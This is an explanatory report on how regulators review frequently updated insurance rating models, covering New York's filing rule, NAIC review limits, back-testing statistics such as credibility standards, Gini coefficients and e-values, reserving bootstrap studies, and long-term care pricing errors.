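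New York has a rule for models that turn credit information into insurance scores for home, car and other personal policies. *Filing of scoring models (or other scoring processes)*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires an insurer to file such a model at least 45 days before using it. The filing must include the model's name, version and edition date, its actual algorithm and at least three worked examples. A vendor may file on behalf of several insurers if it names them.

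A revision to a filed model gets a much lighter review than a new model. The insurer may use the revision immediately and must file a summary within 45 days of doing so. The state can ask for more if the summary is inadequate. The section does not specify how large a change must be for a revision to count as a new model, although that classification determines whether the state sees the model before or after the insurer uses it.

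### A monthly model on the filing calendar

Suppose the car insurer uses a credit-based score in New York and retrains the scoring model every 30 days. If each version counted as a new model, the calendar would run as follows:

| Version | Built and filed | Earliest use | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Day 45 | Day 75 |
| B | Day 30 | Day 75 | Day 105 |
| C | Day 60 | Day 105 | Day 135 |

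If an insurer finishes a new version of its rating model every 30 days and must file each one 45 days before using it, each version will be out of date 15 days before its first use. The insurer could still update its model monthly, and customers would get prices from a version between 45 and 75 days old. Since insurers often use the same rating model for a year or more, that delay alone is a weak argument against advance filing.

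If each version counted as a revision, the insurer would use version A from day 0 to day 30 and could send the summary on day 45. The regulator might first learn of version A 15 days after the insurer stopped using it. The review could still matter because customers would have annual policies at version A's prices, but it would be too late to prevent the sale of those policies.

Prior approval can take longer because the regulator may raise objections. Suppose the first review takes 30 days and the regulator then needs 30 days to review each of two rounds of answers. The process would take 90 days even if the insurer replied instantly, and by then the insurer would have built three newer versions. The insurer would have to decide whether to keep defending the filed version or withdraw it and start again.

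The number of filings is a bigger problem than the delay. An insurer that sold in all 50 states and filed every monthly refresh in each would make 600 filings a year. It can avoid most of them by refreshing its model internally without changing the filed multipliers. The model's output is only a basis for choosing those multipliers, and customers' prices change only when the insurer changes the rating plan. The insurer could check the marriage coefficient every month but file once a year in each state, making 50 filings. This works less well for a tree-based model that calculates the price directly, because there is no separate table of multipliers to keep fixed.

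Continuous learning is the hardest kind of updating to fit into this review system. The white paper sets no binding standards, so it cannot prohibit continuous learning, and under the 2025 checklists each automatic update would be either a refresh or a new model. But if the formula changed every night, the insurer could not supply lasting coefficients, a disruption analysis or sample prices. If the filed plan included the coefficients, the next day's prices would no longer match it. The insurer could file a saved copy and use that to set prices, but customers' prices would then come from an ordinary fixed version.

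### How many reviews the system can handle

States without enough experts can ask NAIC staff for a technical report at no charge, but this help is scarce. The draft *Model Review Manual* that the NAIC (2025) released for comment in June 2025 limited each state to two initial model reviews per calendar month. It restricted the service to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states, with exceptions for innovative models and new products. States that must answer a filing within a fixed time, often 30 days, would share at least four open review slots a month. The task force adopted a revised manual in November 2025.

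Under the draft limits, a state could get 24 initial reviews a year. One insurer that updated a model every month would use half of them. If all 20 of the largest groups updated one model every month, the state would receive 240 versions a year, ten times its allowance. Across 50 states, the same groups would make 12,000 filings a year.

A shared database reduces the duplication. NAIC staff upload their reports, and regulators in participating states can read them and add their own. If each of the 20 groups used the same model everywhere, 240 technical reviews a year could serve all the states, but insurers' models often differ between states. Staff used to write reports comparing a state's version with one they had already reviewed, but under the draft they would do so only if they had time within 30 days of the request.

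For each model, staff would reserve two places beyond the one for the initial report, to assess the insurer's answers to objections. They would aim to finish each assessment within 30 days of receiving the answers from the state.

There is little public evidence on actual review times. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, said its members had generally found NAIC reviews slower than states' own, despite a commitment to a 30-day turnaround. It gave no figures, and its members benefit from faster approval. The claim is still plausible, because an NAIC report adds a step before the state decides.

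### What reviewers have caught

Recent examples from Pennsylvania show that reviewing a filing can prevent bad prices. Many insurers assign customers to an "unknown" category when a data vendor returns no answer. McKenney described a proposed rate for an unknown territory that was more than 1,000% higher than the rate for a known one. The state raised the problem three times before the insurer removed it. In another filing, the insurer proposed to use a score in its prices even though the vendor could not supply one for 45% of policies.

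Some insurers had put customers in the unknown category because the vendor's system was down when the customers requested a quote. A reviewer who reads the rating plan can ask what "unknown" means and question this practice. The usual tests of predictive accuracy might not reveal it, particularly if the historical data contained few outages.

These cases come from a regulator who was arguing for common rules, so they may be more striking than the average filing. They are good evidence that reviewers find serious faults before customers pay for them, but they don't show how many faults get through. Another participant at the November meeting said that some states catch such problems while others lack the staff to do so. If so, the same rating plan could be corrected in Pennsylvania and used unchanged elsewhere.

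Filing reviews also miss price changes caused by new data about a customer, because the filed model stays the same and there is no new version to review. More staff would not solve this problem. At an earlier meeting, recorded in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025), McKenney asked whether a customer's premium could jump just because a vendor had added that person to its database. Roosevelt Mosley, an actuarial consultant whom APCIA had invited to speak, replied that the customer would then have a more accurate rate and that the insurer could cap the increase.

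Pennsylvania's draft regulation would address part of this problem. If more than 2.5% of the data for a variable were missing, insurers would have to ask customers for it, though they could sell the policy in the meantime. Mosley objected that collecting and checking the answers could cost more than the variable was worth, and that some customers would give whatever answer lowered their premium. Missouri's representative, Julie Lederer, opposed further action by the task force because the states were unlikely to agree on a single response.

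### Insurers' objections

Insurers' main complaint about cost is that the checklists are too detailed and prescriptive. APCIA wanted regulators to focus on how insurers validate and use their models, and to let insurers choose suitable statistics. It argued, for example, that the usefulness of p-values depends on the size of the dataset. It also objected to supplying the credentials of every member of a modeling team, since staff may change during a multi-year project.

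The NAIC's staff accepted some of these points. The revised GLM checklist lets an insurer show a variable's significance in any one of five ways and list credentials only for the lead modeller and the reviewing actuary. But staff rejected NAMIC's request to drop the rational explanation for each variable. NAMIC had argued that insurers choose variables for their correlation with losses and that explanations would introduce subjective bias. A staff member wrote in the margin, "I disagree, and the regulators want it." The explanation was a Level 3 item in the white paper and is now essential information.

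The regulators have the stronger argument, because an insurer that tests hundreds of variables will find some that work only by chance, and a variable with no sensible connection to claims deserves a closer look. A plausible explanation cannot prove that a variable affects losses, but the white paper does not require proof of causation. For a refresh, the insurer could usually reuse last year's explanation, so the extra work should be small.

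NAMIC feared that trade secrets might leak as states shared models through the NAIC, so it asked for a public list of participating states and each state's legal authority to share information. The NAIC does not distribute such a list, although states may disclose that they have signed up. The NAIC's standard agreement makes confidential material the state's property and commits the NAIC to resist demands from third parties. New York's rule exempts scoring-model filings from public-records requests.

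Allstate asked the NAIC to tell companies when its staff were reviewing their models and to give them copies of the reports. Allstate said this would help it improve later filings and answer questions from other states. The draft manual let only regulators see the reports. Customers see even less than insurers do. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America told the task force that people can check and correct their credit reports but have no similar protection for most other data that insurers use.

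Sharing a report with the insurer would be particularly useful when updates are frequent, because the insurer would know which concerns the reviewer had settled and could focus its next filing on what had changed. This risks teaching insurers to write filings that satisfy a particular reviewer, but they already learn much the same from states' objections.

NAMIC objected that states, not the NAIC, have the legal authority to regulate rates, and it urged insurance departments to rebuild their own expertise. The NAIC in effect replied through the terms of its service, under which staff do not recommend approval or rejection, send objections to insurers or test whether a model complies with state law. A state that relies on their report must still make those judgments itself.

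Both trade groups also criticised the focus on large insurers. NAMIC called it unfair, and APCIA argued that a small company with few modellers might pose a greater risk than a large one with many. APCIA suggested that regulators grade each insurer's controls over its models from A to C and give priority to insurers with a C. For frequently updated models, this would send scarce reviewers to the insurers least likely to catch their own mistakes, but someone would have to inspect the controls first and then keep the grades current.

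## Back-testing: how much experience a model version needs

A regulator can review a rating model's data and logic before anyone buys a policy, but only later claims show whether its predictions were right. An insurer with 100,000 car policies needs about seven and a half months of claims to reliably detect a 5% error. If the insurer replaces the model every month, each version will be out of use long before the insurer can reliably detect an error of that size.

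### The main tests

The simplest back-test is the actual-to-expected ratio, which is observed claims divided by predicted claims. If the model predicts 5,000 claims in a year and 5,250 arrive, the ratio is 1.05.

A ratio of 1.00 can hide errors that cancel out. To find them, actuaries often check calibration by decile: they sort the policies by predicted risk, divide them into ten equal groups and calculate the ratio for each group. This invented example has only five groups, each with 20,000 policies that ran for a full year:

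| Group | Predicted claims | Actual claims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest predicted risk) | 400 | 480 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 700 | 740 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 900 | 910 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,150 | 0.96 |
| 5 (highest predicted risk) | 1,800 | 1,720 | 0.96 |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 |

The model predicts total claims exactly, but it predicts too few for the safest drivers and too many for the riskiest, so the riskiest drivers subsidise the others.

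A lift chart plots the predicted and actual figures for the same groups in order. The steeper the actual line, the better the model separates safe drivers from risky ones. Here the actual claim rate rises from 2.4% to 8.6%, a factor of 3.6, while the model predicted a factor of 4.5. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) weights each policy by how long it ran. This matters because drivers often cancel after an accident, so short policies can have unusually high claim rates. In one constructed example, a model looks perfectly calibrated when every policy counts equally, but the correct weights show that it undercharges the cheaper policies by about 42 on premiums of 800 to 1,000.

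The Gini coefficient measures only how well a model ranks customers. Suppose two of ten drivers make a claim, and the model ranked them first and fourth for risk. There are 16 ways to pair a driver who claimed with one who did not. The model ranked the claimant higher in 14 pairs and lower in two, so the Gini coefficient is (14 − 2)/16 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

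When claims differ in number or size, actuaries use a more general definition of the Gini coefficient. They plot the share of all claims that comes from the 10% of customers the model ranks as riskiest, then the riskiest 20%, and so on. The coefficient is the area between this curve and the diagonal, divided by the same area for a perfect ranking.

A double-lift chart compares an old model with a new one. The actuary divides the new prediction by the old one for each policy, sorts the policies by this ratio and compares both predictions with actual costs. In this invented example, the table shows three of the groups:

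| New prediction relative to old | Old model | New model | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | $200 | $160 | $168 |
| About the same | $180 | $180 | $182 |
| Much higher | $170 | $215 | $205 |

The new model is closer to the actual cost in both groups where the models' predictions differ. But it overshoots in both, so the best prediction may lie between the old model's and the new one's.

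### Hold-out data and later claims

An actuary can run all these tests on hold-out data before launch, or on claims that arrive afterwards. Hold-out tests are quick and can reveal overfitting. But the hold-out data usually come from the same years as the training data, so these tests cannot show whether conditions have changed since.

Testing a model on later claims takes time. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) describes an annual cycle in which an insurer builds a model in 2024 on claims from 2020 to 2023 and uses it to set prices for 2025. In 2025 the insurer tests the model on claims from 2024 and decides whether to keep it for 2026. By then, the newest claims used to build the model are more than a year old.

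Brauer and colleagues tried these tests on a French car-insurance dataset. They simulated the claims, so they knew whether the model was right. On 67,801 test policies, the model predicted a claim rate of 7.39% and the simulated rate was 7.19%. Their calibration test gave a p-value of 0.56, correctly suggesting that the gap was due to chance.

They then raised every driver's claim rate by 10%. The calibration test detected the change, with a p-value of 0.004. The Gini test missed it, with a p-value of 0.72, because a uniform increase leaves the ranking the same. In another experiment, they raised claim rates only for drivers over 30, with larger increases at older ages. When 60-year-olds had 15% more claims, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.289 to 0.268, which was still within the range of chance. The Gini test's p-value fell to 0.02 only when the increase for 60-year-olds reached 25%.

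The Gini coefficient is also noisy in small samples. Its standard deviation was 0.012 with all 67,801 policies, 0.031 with 10,000 and 0.14 with 500. *A Posteriori Risk Classification and Ratemaking with Random Effects* (2022) compared several insurance models. Two had the highest Gini values on the training data, but on the test data the margins of error were too wide to tell any of the models apart.

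A change in record-keeping can look like a decline in the model's performance. When Brauer and colleagues split policy records into shorter periods, the model's coefficients stayed the same but its Gini coefficient fell from 0.289 to 0.277, about one standard deviation. They recommend combining each policyholder's records in both the old and new data before testing.

### How many claims are enough?

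Sample-size calculations usually assume that claim counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Its variance equals its mean, so if a model correctly predicts an average of λ claims, the actual number will typically differ from λ by about √λ. As a share of the prediction, this standard error is 1/√λ.

With 100,000 policies and a yearly claim rate of 5%, the insurer expects about 417 claims a month. The relative standard error of that count is 1/√417, or about 4.9%. In a typical month, chance alone could therefore produce an error as large as the 5% the insurer wants to detect.

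Actuaries have long had a rule for how much experience to trust. O'Reilly's *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* traces it to a 1914 paper by Mowbray on workers' compensation. A body of claims has full credibility, meaning that the insurer can rely on it alone, if the count is likely enough to fall close to its true mean. For a margin k, the condition is that kλ must be at least z standard deviations, or z√λ. Solving for λ gives:

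λ ≥ (z/k)²

With 90% confidence (z = 1.645) and a 5% margin, full credibility requires (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims, which the insurer collects in 2.6 months. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* notes that the choice of 90% and 5% is a matter of judgment. At the same margin, 95% confidence requires about 1,537 claims.

If an insurer has fewer claims than the full standard of 1,082, it weights its new experience by the square root of the ratio of its claim count to that standard. One month's 417 claims get a weight of √(417/1,082), or 0.62. If claims ran 10% above the prediction that month, the insurer would raise its estimate by 6.2%.

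The figure of 1,082 covers only the number of claims. Mayerson, Jones and Bowers pointed out in *On the Credibility of the Pure Premium* that most early work on credibility ignored claim amounts. To include them, actuaries multiply the standard by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of claim size divided by its mean. If claims average $3,464 with a standard deviation of $1,900, as in the teaching example, the standard rises to about 1,410 claims. For injury claims with a standard deviation three times the mean, it would be about 10,800 claims, which would take 26 months to accumulate at the same claim rate.

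Full credibility makes an estimate fairly stable, but detecting an error reliably takes more claims. Suppose the actuary accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real error, which statisticians call 80% power. The alarm threshold must be 1.96 standard errors from the prediction, and the real error must lie another 0.84 beyond that. For a 5% error, the requirement is:

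((1.96 + 0.84)/0.05)² = 3,136 expected claims

| Error to detect | Expected claims needed | Time with 417 claims a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 196 | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 784 | 1.9 months |
| 5% | 3,136 | 7.5 months |
| 2% | 19,600 | 3.9 years |

One month of experience is enough to catch a serious fault but has only about an 18% chance of revealing a 5% error. These figures apply only if the insurer learns of every claim immediately.

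The 7.5-month figure also depends on the insurer testing the version on all 100,000 policies, including those that other versions priced. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, a version in use for one month prices only about 8,333 policies. Those policies produce 417 claims over their full year, far fewer than the 3,136 the test needs.

Real claims are also less independent than the Poisson model assumes, since one hailstorm can damage hundreds of cars. If such events doubled the variance, the insurer would need twice as many claims and would have to wait 15 months instead of 7.5.

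### Rare losses

Insurers also use models to estimate extreme losses, such as the annual loss they should exceed only once in 200 years. A year in which losses exceed the estimate is a breach. The economist Paul Kupiec published a standard test of such estimates in 1995. It compares the breach rate the model implies, p, with the x breaches that occurred in n periods:

LR = −2 ln [ (1 − p)^(n−x) p^x / ( (1 − x/n)^(n−x) (x/n)^x ) ]

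The numerator is the probability of the observed record if the model is right, and the denominator is its probability under the breach rate that best fits the record. The test rejects the model at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84.

The test works reasonably well for banks because they can check their estimates every trading day. With 250 days and a stated breach rate of 1%, a bank expects 2.5 breaches. Seven breaches give a test statistic of 5.5, so the test rejects the model.

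An insurer with 20 years of annual losses has far less data for testing its model. If the true breach rate is 0.5% a year, as the model states, the probability of 20 years without a breach is 0.995²⁰, or 0.90. If the true rate is 2%, the probability is still 0.67. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish a good model from one that badly understates the risk. One breach gives a Kupiec value of 2.8, which is too low to reject the model. Two breaches are enough, but if the true rate is 2%, the chance of two or more in 20 years is only about 6%.

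By the rule of three, an actuary who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability r, the probability of no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

For 20 clean years, this limit is 15% a year. Bringing it down to 0.5% would take 600 clean years. Pooling 20 years of records from 30 insurers would not be enough, because the same hurricane can hit all 30.

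The rule also applies to the language model that reads adjusters' notes. If it misses none of the injuries in 300 independently chosen injury notes, its miss rate could still be as high as 1%. When the vendor replaces the model, the insurer has to restart the count.

### Two traps of repeated updating

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If an insurer tests twelve correct versions on separate months of claims, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

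Repeated tests on accumulating data reuse the earlier observations, so their false alarms tend to coincide. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), testing a growing dataset ten times at the 5% level gave a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. Testing at the 0.5% level each time reduced that chance to 3%.

A stricter threshold also makes real errors harder to find. If the car insurer divided its 5% false-alarm allowance among twelve tests, each test would need about 5,500 expected claims, instead of 3,136, to detect a 5% error with 80% power.

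For annual tests, Brauer and colleagues suggest loosening the threshold to around 32%, because an unnecessary review usually does less harm than leaving a bad model in use. That is reasonable for a test run once a year, but an insurer that used the same threshold every month would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm a year, and its staff might stop taking alarms seriously.

The other mistake is to reuse the same hold-out data for every new version. If the modeller sees each result and keeps the changes that score well, some of those changes will fit only the quirks of the hold-out data. The data then gradually become part of the training process, even if the model never trains on them directly.

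Testing many changes on the same data can get worse versions of a model approved. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes against the same 100 test cases. They started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. When each change was tested separately at the 10% level, the developer had a 75% chance of getting at least one inferior version approved. By the end, the measured AUC (the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, while the true AUC had fallen by an average of 0.025.

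The simulated developer was deliberately trying to exploit a test set of only 100 cases, so an honest insurer with a large hold-out set should do much better. But modellers can overfit to the test set without meaning to, because they normally choose the version with the best score.

Feng and colleagues' remedy is to tell the developer only whether each version passed, and to have all the tests share a fixed error allowance. A simple form of this is very strict, because the allowance must cover every version the developer might submit, and each pass or fail can lead to a different next one. Over twelve updates there are 4,095 possible versions, or only twelve if the developer follows a retraining plan fixed in advance.

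In a second simulation, the developer made mostly good updates and could run up to 15 tests on 800 cases. An average of two updates passed under a standard correction for multiple tests. An average of 5.5 passed under a method that reused the error allowance after each approval and took account of a retraining plan fixed in advance, and the final model's AUC was 0.80 instead of 0.75. The guarantee depends on the test cases still representing future customers, so an insurer would have to replace old hold-out data as its market changed, even if nobody had overused it.

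### Testing a model that keeps changing

An insurer that cannot judge each version in time can instead judge the retraining procedure, the fixed steps that turn new data into a new version. Cross-validation does this with past data. The actuary divides the data into, say, ten parts, builds a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing.

Ten-fold cross-validation produces ten different models, so the average score describes the training procedure, as *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) explains. The version that goes into use may perform better or worse than that average. The usual margins of error are too narrow, according to *Cross-validation* (2021).

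The insurer can also pool the live results of successive versions. Twelve monthly versions produce about 5,000 claims, enough to detect an average error of 4% with 80% power. This assumes that the procedure stays the same and that its faults affect most versions. If eleven versions were right and one had 20% more claims than it predicted, the pooled ratio of actual to predicted claims would be only 1.017, well within the range of chance. But that month's own ratio would be about four standard errors too high, so the insurer should look at both the pooled and monthly ratios.

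Some evidence suggests that monitoring can work across versions. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) reports simulations in which a continually retrained medical model could have the same false-alarm rate as a fixed one while its ability to rank patients improved. The underlying risks were stable, so the simulations are weaker evidence about a changing market.

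Rolling-origin tests can show how well a modelling procedure predicts claims as conditions change. The actuary trains a model on claims up to the end of 2021 and tests it on 2022, then trains on claims up to the end of 2022 and tests it on 2023, and so on. Each model must use only what the insurer knew at the time, including its incomplete estimates of recent claims. The main assumption is that future changes will resemble past ones. Even several years of tests might not include a new kind of fraud or a sudden rise in repair costs.

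The same test can show whether monthly updates are worth making. The actuary runs one series with monthly retraining and another with annual retraining, then compares their errors. Côté and Côté cite a 2025 study by Zanotti in which less frequent retraining preserved forecast accuracy and cut costs. If that held for the car insurer, the simplest solution would be to keep each version in use longer.

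Insurers can also keep old versions running in parallel without letting them set prices. The January version can continue predicting claims for current customers until September, when there will be enough claims to judge it. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) recommends a similar use of simpler models as controls, so that staff can investigate when the live model's performance differs sharply from theirs. Since all the models face the same claims, a bad winter affects every result and is less likely to be mistaken for a fault in one version.

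Running an old version in parallel with the live one requires a usable copy of the old version and its inputs, which a vendor may not provide. The insurer also sees claims only from customers who accepted the live version's prices. The old version's prices might have attracted different customers, so the comparison can test the old version's predictions for current customers but not the profit the insurer would have made by using it.

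### Tests that allow repeated looks

Sequential tests let an insurer check the evidence every month without raising the overall false-alarm rate. One kind uses e-values, which track the winnings from an imaginary series of bets. The insurer starts with $1 and bets each month that claims will be higher than the model predicts, at odds that would be fair if the model were right. If the total grows very large, the model is probably wrong.

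For a bet that claims are running 5% too high, a month with λ predicted claims and N actual claims multiplies the stake by:

1.05^N × e^(−0.05λ)

If the model predicts 417 claims, the stake is multiplied by 1.68 when 438 arrive and by 0.60 when exactly 417 arrive. If the model is right, the average factor is exactly 1.

*On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) explains why the insurer can check as often as it likes. If the model is right, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality (1939). An insurer that raises the alarm when the stake reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

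The bets can also continue across versions. Each month the insurer uses the prediction of whichever version is live, so the test checks whether the whole series of predictions has been right. The insurer must fix each prediction and bet before seeing the claims, and the Poisson assumption must hold. An alarm does not identify the faulty version, so the insurer would still need to check the monthly ratios.

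A test that allows monthly checks takes longer to detect a problem. If claims ran 5% above the predictions, a normal approximation suggests the stake would have an 80% chance of reaching $20 within about ten months. A single test for high claims at a date fixed in advance would need about six months for the same chance of detection. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a sequential test of calibration. Adding a faster detector can give early warning of temporary shifts, but it weakens the guarantee against false alarms. The sequential test is also not very sensitive at first, and unstable data could raise its false-alarm rate.

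Recent work extends these tests to expected shortfall, the average size of the losses beyond a chosen extreme level. Many earlier tests needed a fixed sample size or restrictive assumptions, or were accurate only in large samples. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) introduces two tests that need only the observed losses and the forecasts. One assumes that losses are independent and follow the same distribution, while the other allows them to change over time, but only according to a particular statistical model with fixed parameters.

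Sequential tests cannot make up for missing evidence about rare losses. Suppose an insurer bets that the yearly breach rate is 2% instead of the stated 0.5%. Each breach multiplies the stake by four and each clean year reduces it by about 1.5%, so reaching $20 takes at least three breaches. At a true rate of 2%, three breaches would take 150 years on average.

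## What later claims showed about reserving and long-term care models

A single insurer may never collect enough data to test its estimates of extreme losses, but researchers can pool hundreds of insurers' records and compare old forecasts with what the insurers eventually paid. In these tests, the standard method for estimating claims reserves gave ranges that were much too narrow. In US long-term care insurance, most insurers made the same pricing errors at the same time, and their customers were still facing premium increases two decades later.

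### The chain-ladder method

The chain ladder forecasts how recent claims will grow, based on how older ones grew. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) describes it as the most widely used reserving technique outside life insurance. Each row of this invented triangle shows the total paid so far, in millions of dollars, on one year's accidents. Figures in italics are forecasts.

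| Accident year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 160 | 176 |
| 2024 | 120 | 170 | *187* |
| 2025 | 110 | *165* | *181.5* |

Between the first and second years, combined payments for 2023 and 2024 grew from $220 million to $330 million, a factor of 1.5. Between the second and third, payments for 2023 grew by a factor of 1.1. Applying these factors to the latest figures gives the forecasts. If all claims close within three years, the insurer still owes $17 million for 2024 and $71.5 million for 2025, so it needs a reserve of $88.5 million.

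A change in the pace of settlement can distort the chain ladder's forecast. Suppose adjusters worked faster in 2025 and paid $10 million that they would normally have paid a year later. The true total for 2025 is then $165 million, with $55 million left to pay, but the chain ladder still forecasts $71.5 million in remaining payments.

Actuaries often use a bootstrap to put a range around the forecast. The software measures how far past payments departed from the fitted pattern, reshuffles those departures to create thousands of alternative triangles, and repeats the forecast for each one, adding random noise. If 10% of the simulated reserves exceed $100 million, $100 million is the 90th percentile.

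### How often outcomes fell outside the range

Leong, Wang and Chen tested the bootstrap on the annual statements of large US insurers in seven lines of business. For each year from 1989 to 2002, they ran it on the payments known at the time and checked where the eventual payments on that year's accidents fell in the simulated range. They had to estimate some of the last payments for 2001 and 2002.

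There were 1,038 forecasts for home insurance. About 20% of the outcomes were above the forecast's 90th percentile and 30% were below its 10th, while a correct model would have put 10% in each group. About half of the outcomes therefore fell outside a range that should have contained 80% of them.

In any one year, most companies' errors ran in the same direction, so an insurer that compared its results with its competitors' would have found nothing unusual. For accidents in 2000, 46 of 75 home insurers paid more than the 90th percentile of their predicted distribution, and for accidents in 1996, 45 of 76 paid less than the 10th. If the companies' errors had been independent, about eight would have done so each time.

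Leong, Wang and Chen concluded that the bootstrap captures chance variation in claims but not changes that affect every insurer, such as inflation or new laws. They widened and shifted the ranges until the model passed their test. Shapland (2019), in *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models*, objected that to use the shift, an actuary would have to guess where the market was in the industry's cycle of high and low reserves.

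Shapland also ran a much larger test, with 30,707 sets of triangles from 1,679 companies. All eight models gave ranges that were too narrow. The test used standard settings throughout because nobody could tailor the assumptions to so many datasets. A careful actuary might have done better on some of them.

Reserving models can understate the risk of high claims even when conditions do not change. Shapland describes a test by a UK working party on simulated claims that met the models' assumptions exactly. With ten years of data, outcomes exceeded the bootstrap's 99th percentile 2.6% of the time instead of 1%. For the Mack model, which calculates a range around the chain-ladder forecast by formula, the figure was 8.4%. With 100 years of data, it fell to 2.1%, so much of the Mack model's error came from estimating its parameters from too little data.

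Meyers (2019), in *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models*, looked for the cause by trying different models on the same claims. Meyers chose insurers whose business had been fairly stable and used 200 triangles from their 1997 statements, 50 each from personal car, commercial car, workers' compensation and other liability insurance, with outcomes up to 2006. If a model is right, 30% of outcomes should fall below its 30th percentile, 60% below its 60th, and so on. Meyers rejected a model if the largest departure from this pattern exceeded 9.6 percentage points.

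The kind of error depended on the data. When the Mack model used payments plus adjusters' estimates for open claims, its ranges were too narrow and the largest departure was 15.4 points. When the models used payments alone, their forecasts were generally too high, with departures of 23.1 points for Mack and 24.1 for the bootstrap.

A model that allowed for changes in the speed of settlement fitted the later payments well. This suggests the standard models missed something an actuary could have found in the original data. But Meyers developed the alternative models on a database whose outcomes were already known, and stressed that they needed testing on other periods. Almost all the models in the study also failed a stricter test that gives more weight to extreme outcomes.

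The newest test, *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (Van Oirbeek, 2026), applied the bootstrap to a broader selection from the same database, with similar results. Only 50.7% of outcomes fell within the 95% ranges, while 44% fell below and 5% above. Payments in the median portfolio were 70% of the chain-ladder forecast.

When simulated claims followed a stable pattern, the same bootstrap's 95% ranges contained 91.5% of outcomes. Van Oirbeek then made simulated claim rates fall by about 18% a year, starting near the end of the observed data. The share of outcomes below the range rose from 3% to 31%. A change in conditions could therefore have produced the errors in the real data, though the simulation does not prove this. Choosing a different formula for the random variation helped little, because the centre of the range was in the wrong place.

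The way Van Oirbeek chose the portfolios probably explains some of the 44%. Each portfolio needed a forecast reserve above $100,000, which favours portfolios whose forecasts happened to be too high. A quarter of them also had very sparse data. Among portfolios with payments in at least half of the triangle's cells, 28% of outcomes fell below the range and 6% above. The claims come from accidents between 1988 and 1997, so this 2026 study provides little evidence of how the method performs today.

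All these studies tested a formula, while real reserves also depend on judgement. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* explains that actuaries rarely use the fitted pattern unchanged. They can test some adjustments, such as giving recent years more weight, against past claims. But they have to rely on judgement alone when adjusting for a change that has not yet appeared in the data.

Judgement does not always improve reserve estimates. Across the seven lines that Leong, Wang and Chen studied, insurers' own estimates of the total cost of accidents in 2000 later rose by 12%, while the plain chain-ladder estimate for the industry was about right. Underestimates like this leave insurers with too little in reserve, and in a 2010 study the rating agency A.M. Best attributed about 40% of financial impairments among US non-life insurers over four decades to deficient reserves.

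### Long-term care: small errors over many years

When insurers began selling long-term care policies widely in the 1980s and 1990s, they had few claims of their own to learn from. They often took rates of illness and disability from the general population, and rates of death and cancellation from other kinds of insurance, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Understanding Premium Rate Increases on Private Long-term Care Insurance* (2016).

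Eaton (2016), in *Long-Term Care Insurance*, a study for the Society of Actuaries, collected the assumptions that six insurers had used to price new policies in three different years. The table combines the six insurers' averages with figures from the Academy:

| Assumption for new policies | 2000 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who cancel in the first year | 8.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Customers who cancel each year in the long run | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
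| Claim costs (2000 = 100) | 100 | 117 | 154 |
| Death rates (2000 = 100) | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Yearly investment return | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Premium for the same benefits (2000 = 100) | 100 | 125 | 215 |

Cancellations, which actuaries call lapses, help pay for these policies. A customer who cancels after paying for ten years usually leaves money behind for other customers' claims. If fewer people cancel, the insurer has more claims to pay when its customers are old.

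The gap between 2.8% and 0.7% compounds over time. Suppose 1,000 people buy policies at 60 and the long-run rate applies from the second year. Ignoring deaths, about 460 would still have their policies at 85 under the 2000 assumptions, compared with about 800 under the 2014 ones. Lower death rates would widen the gap.

Investment returns compound too, so a $1,000 premium paid at age 60 grows to about $4,720 by age 85 at 6.4% a year, but to only about $3,080 at 4.6%. The insurer would have more claimants to pay and about a third less money from each early premium.

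Claims per customer were also higher than expected. The Academy reports that the claim costs assumed in 2000 were 70% of those in a later study of insurers' experience from 2000 to 2011. Actual costs were therefore about 43% above the assumption.

The rise in new premiums to 215% of their 2000 level overstates the original mistake, because insurers also raised their target return from 10% to 25% over the period. On the other hand, all six insurers had sold the product continuously for at least 15 years, so the averages leave out companies that had stopped selling it.

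Existing customers paid for much of the error through higher premiums. Insurers had marketed the early policies as having level premiums for life, though they did not guarantee this. They later raised premiums by 25% to 100% in a single year, sometimes repeatedly. Most insurers stopped selling the product, and many tried to sell or reinsure their existing policies.

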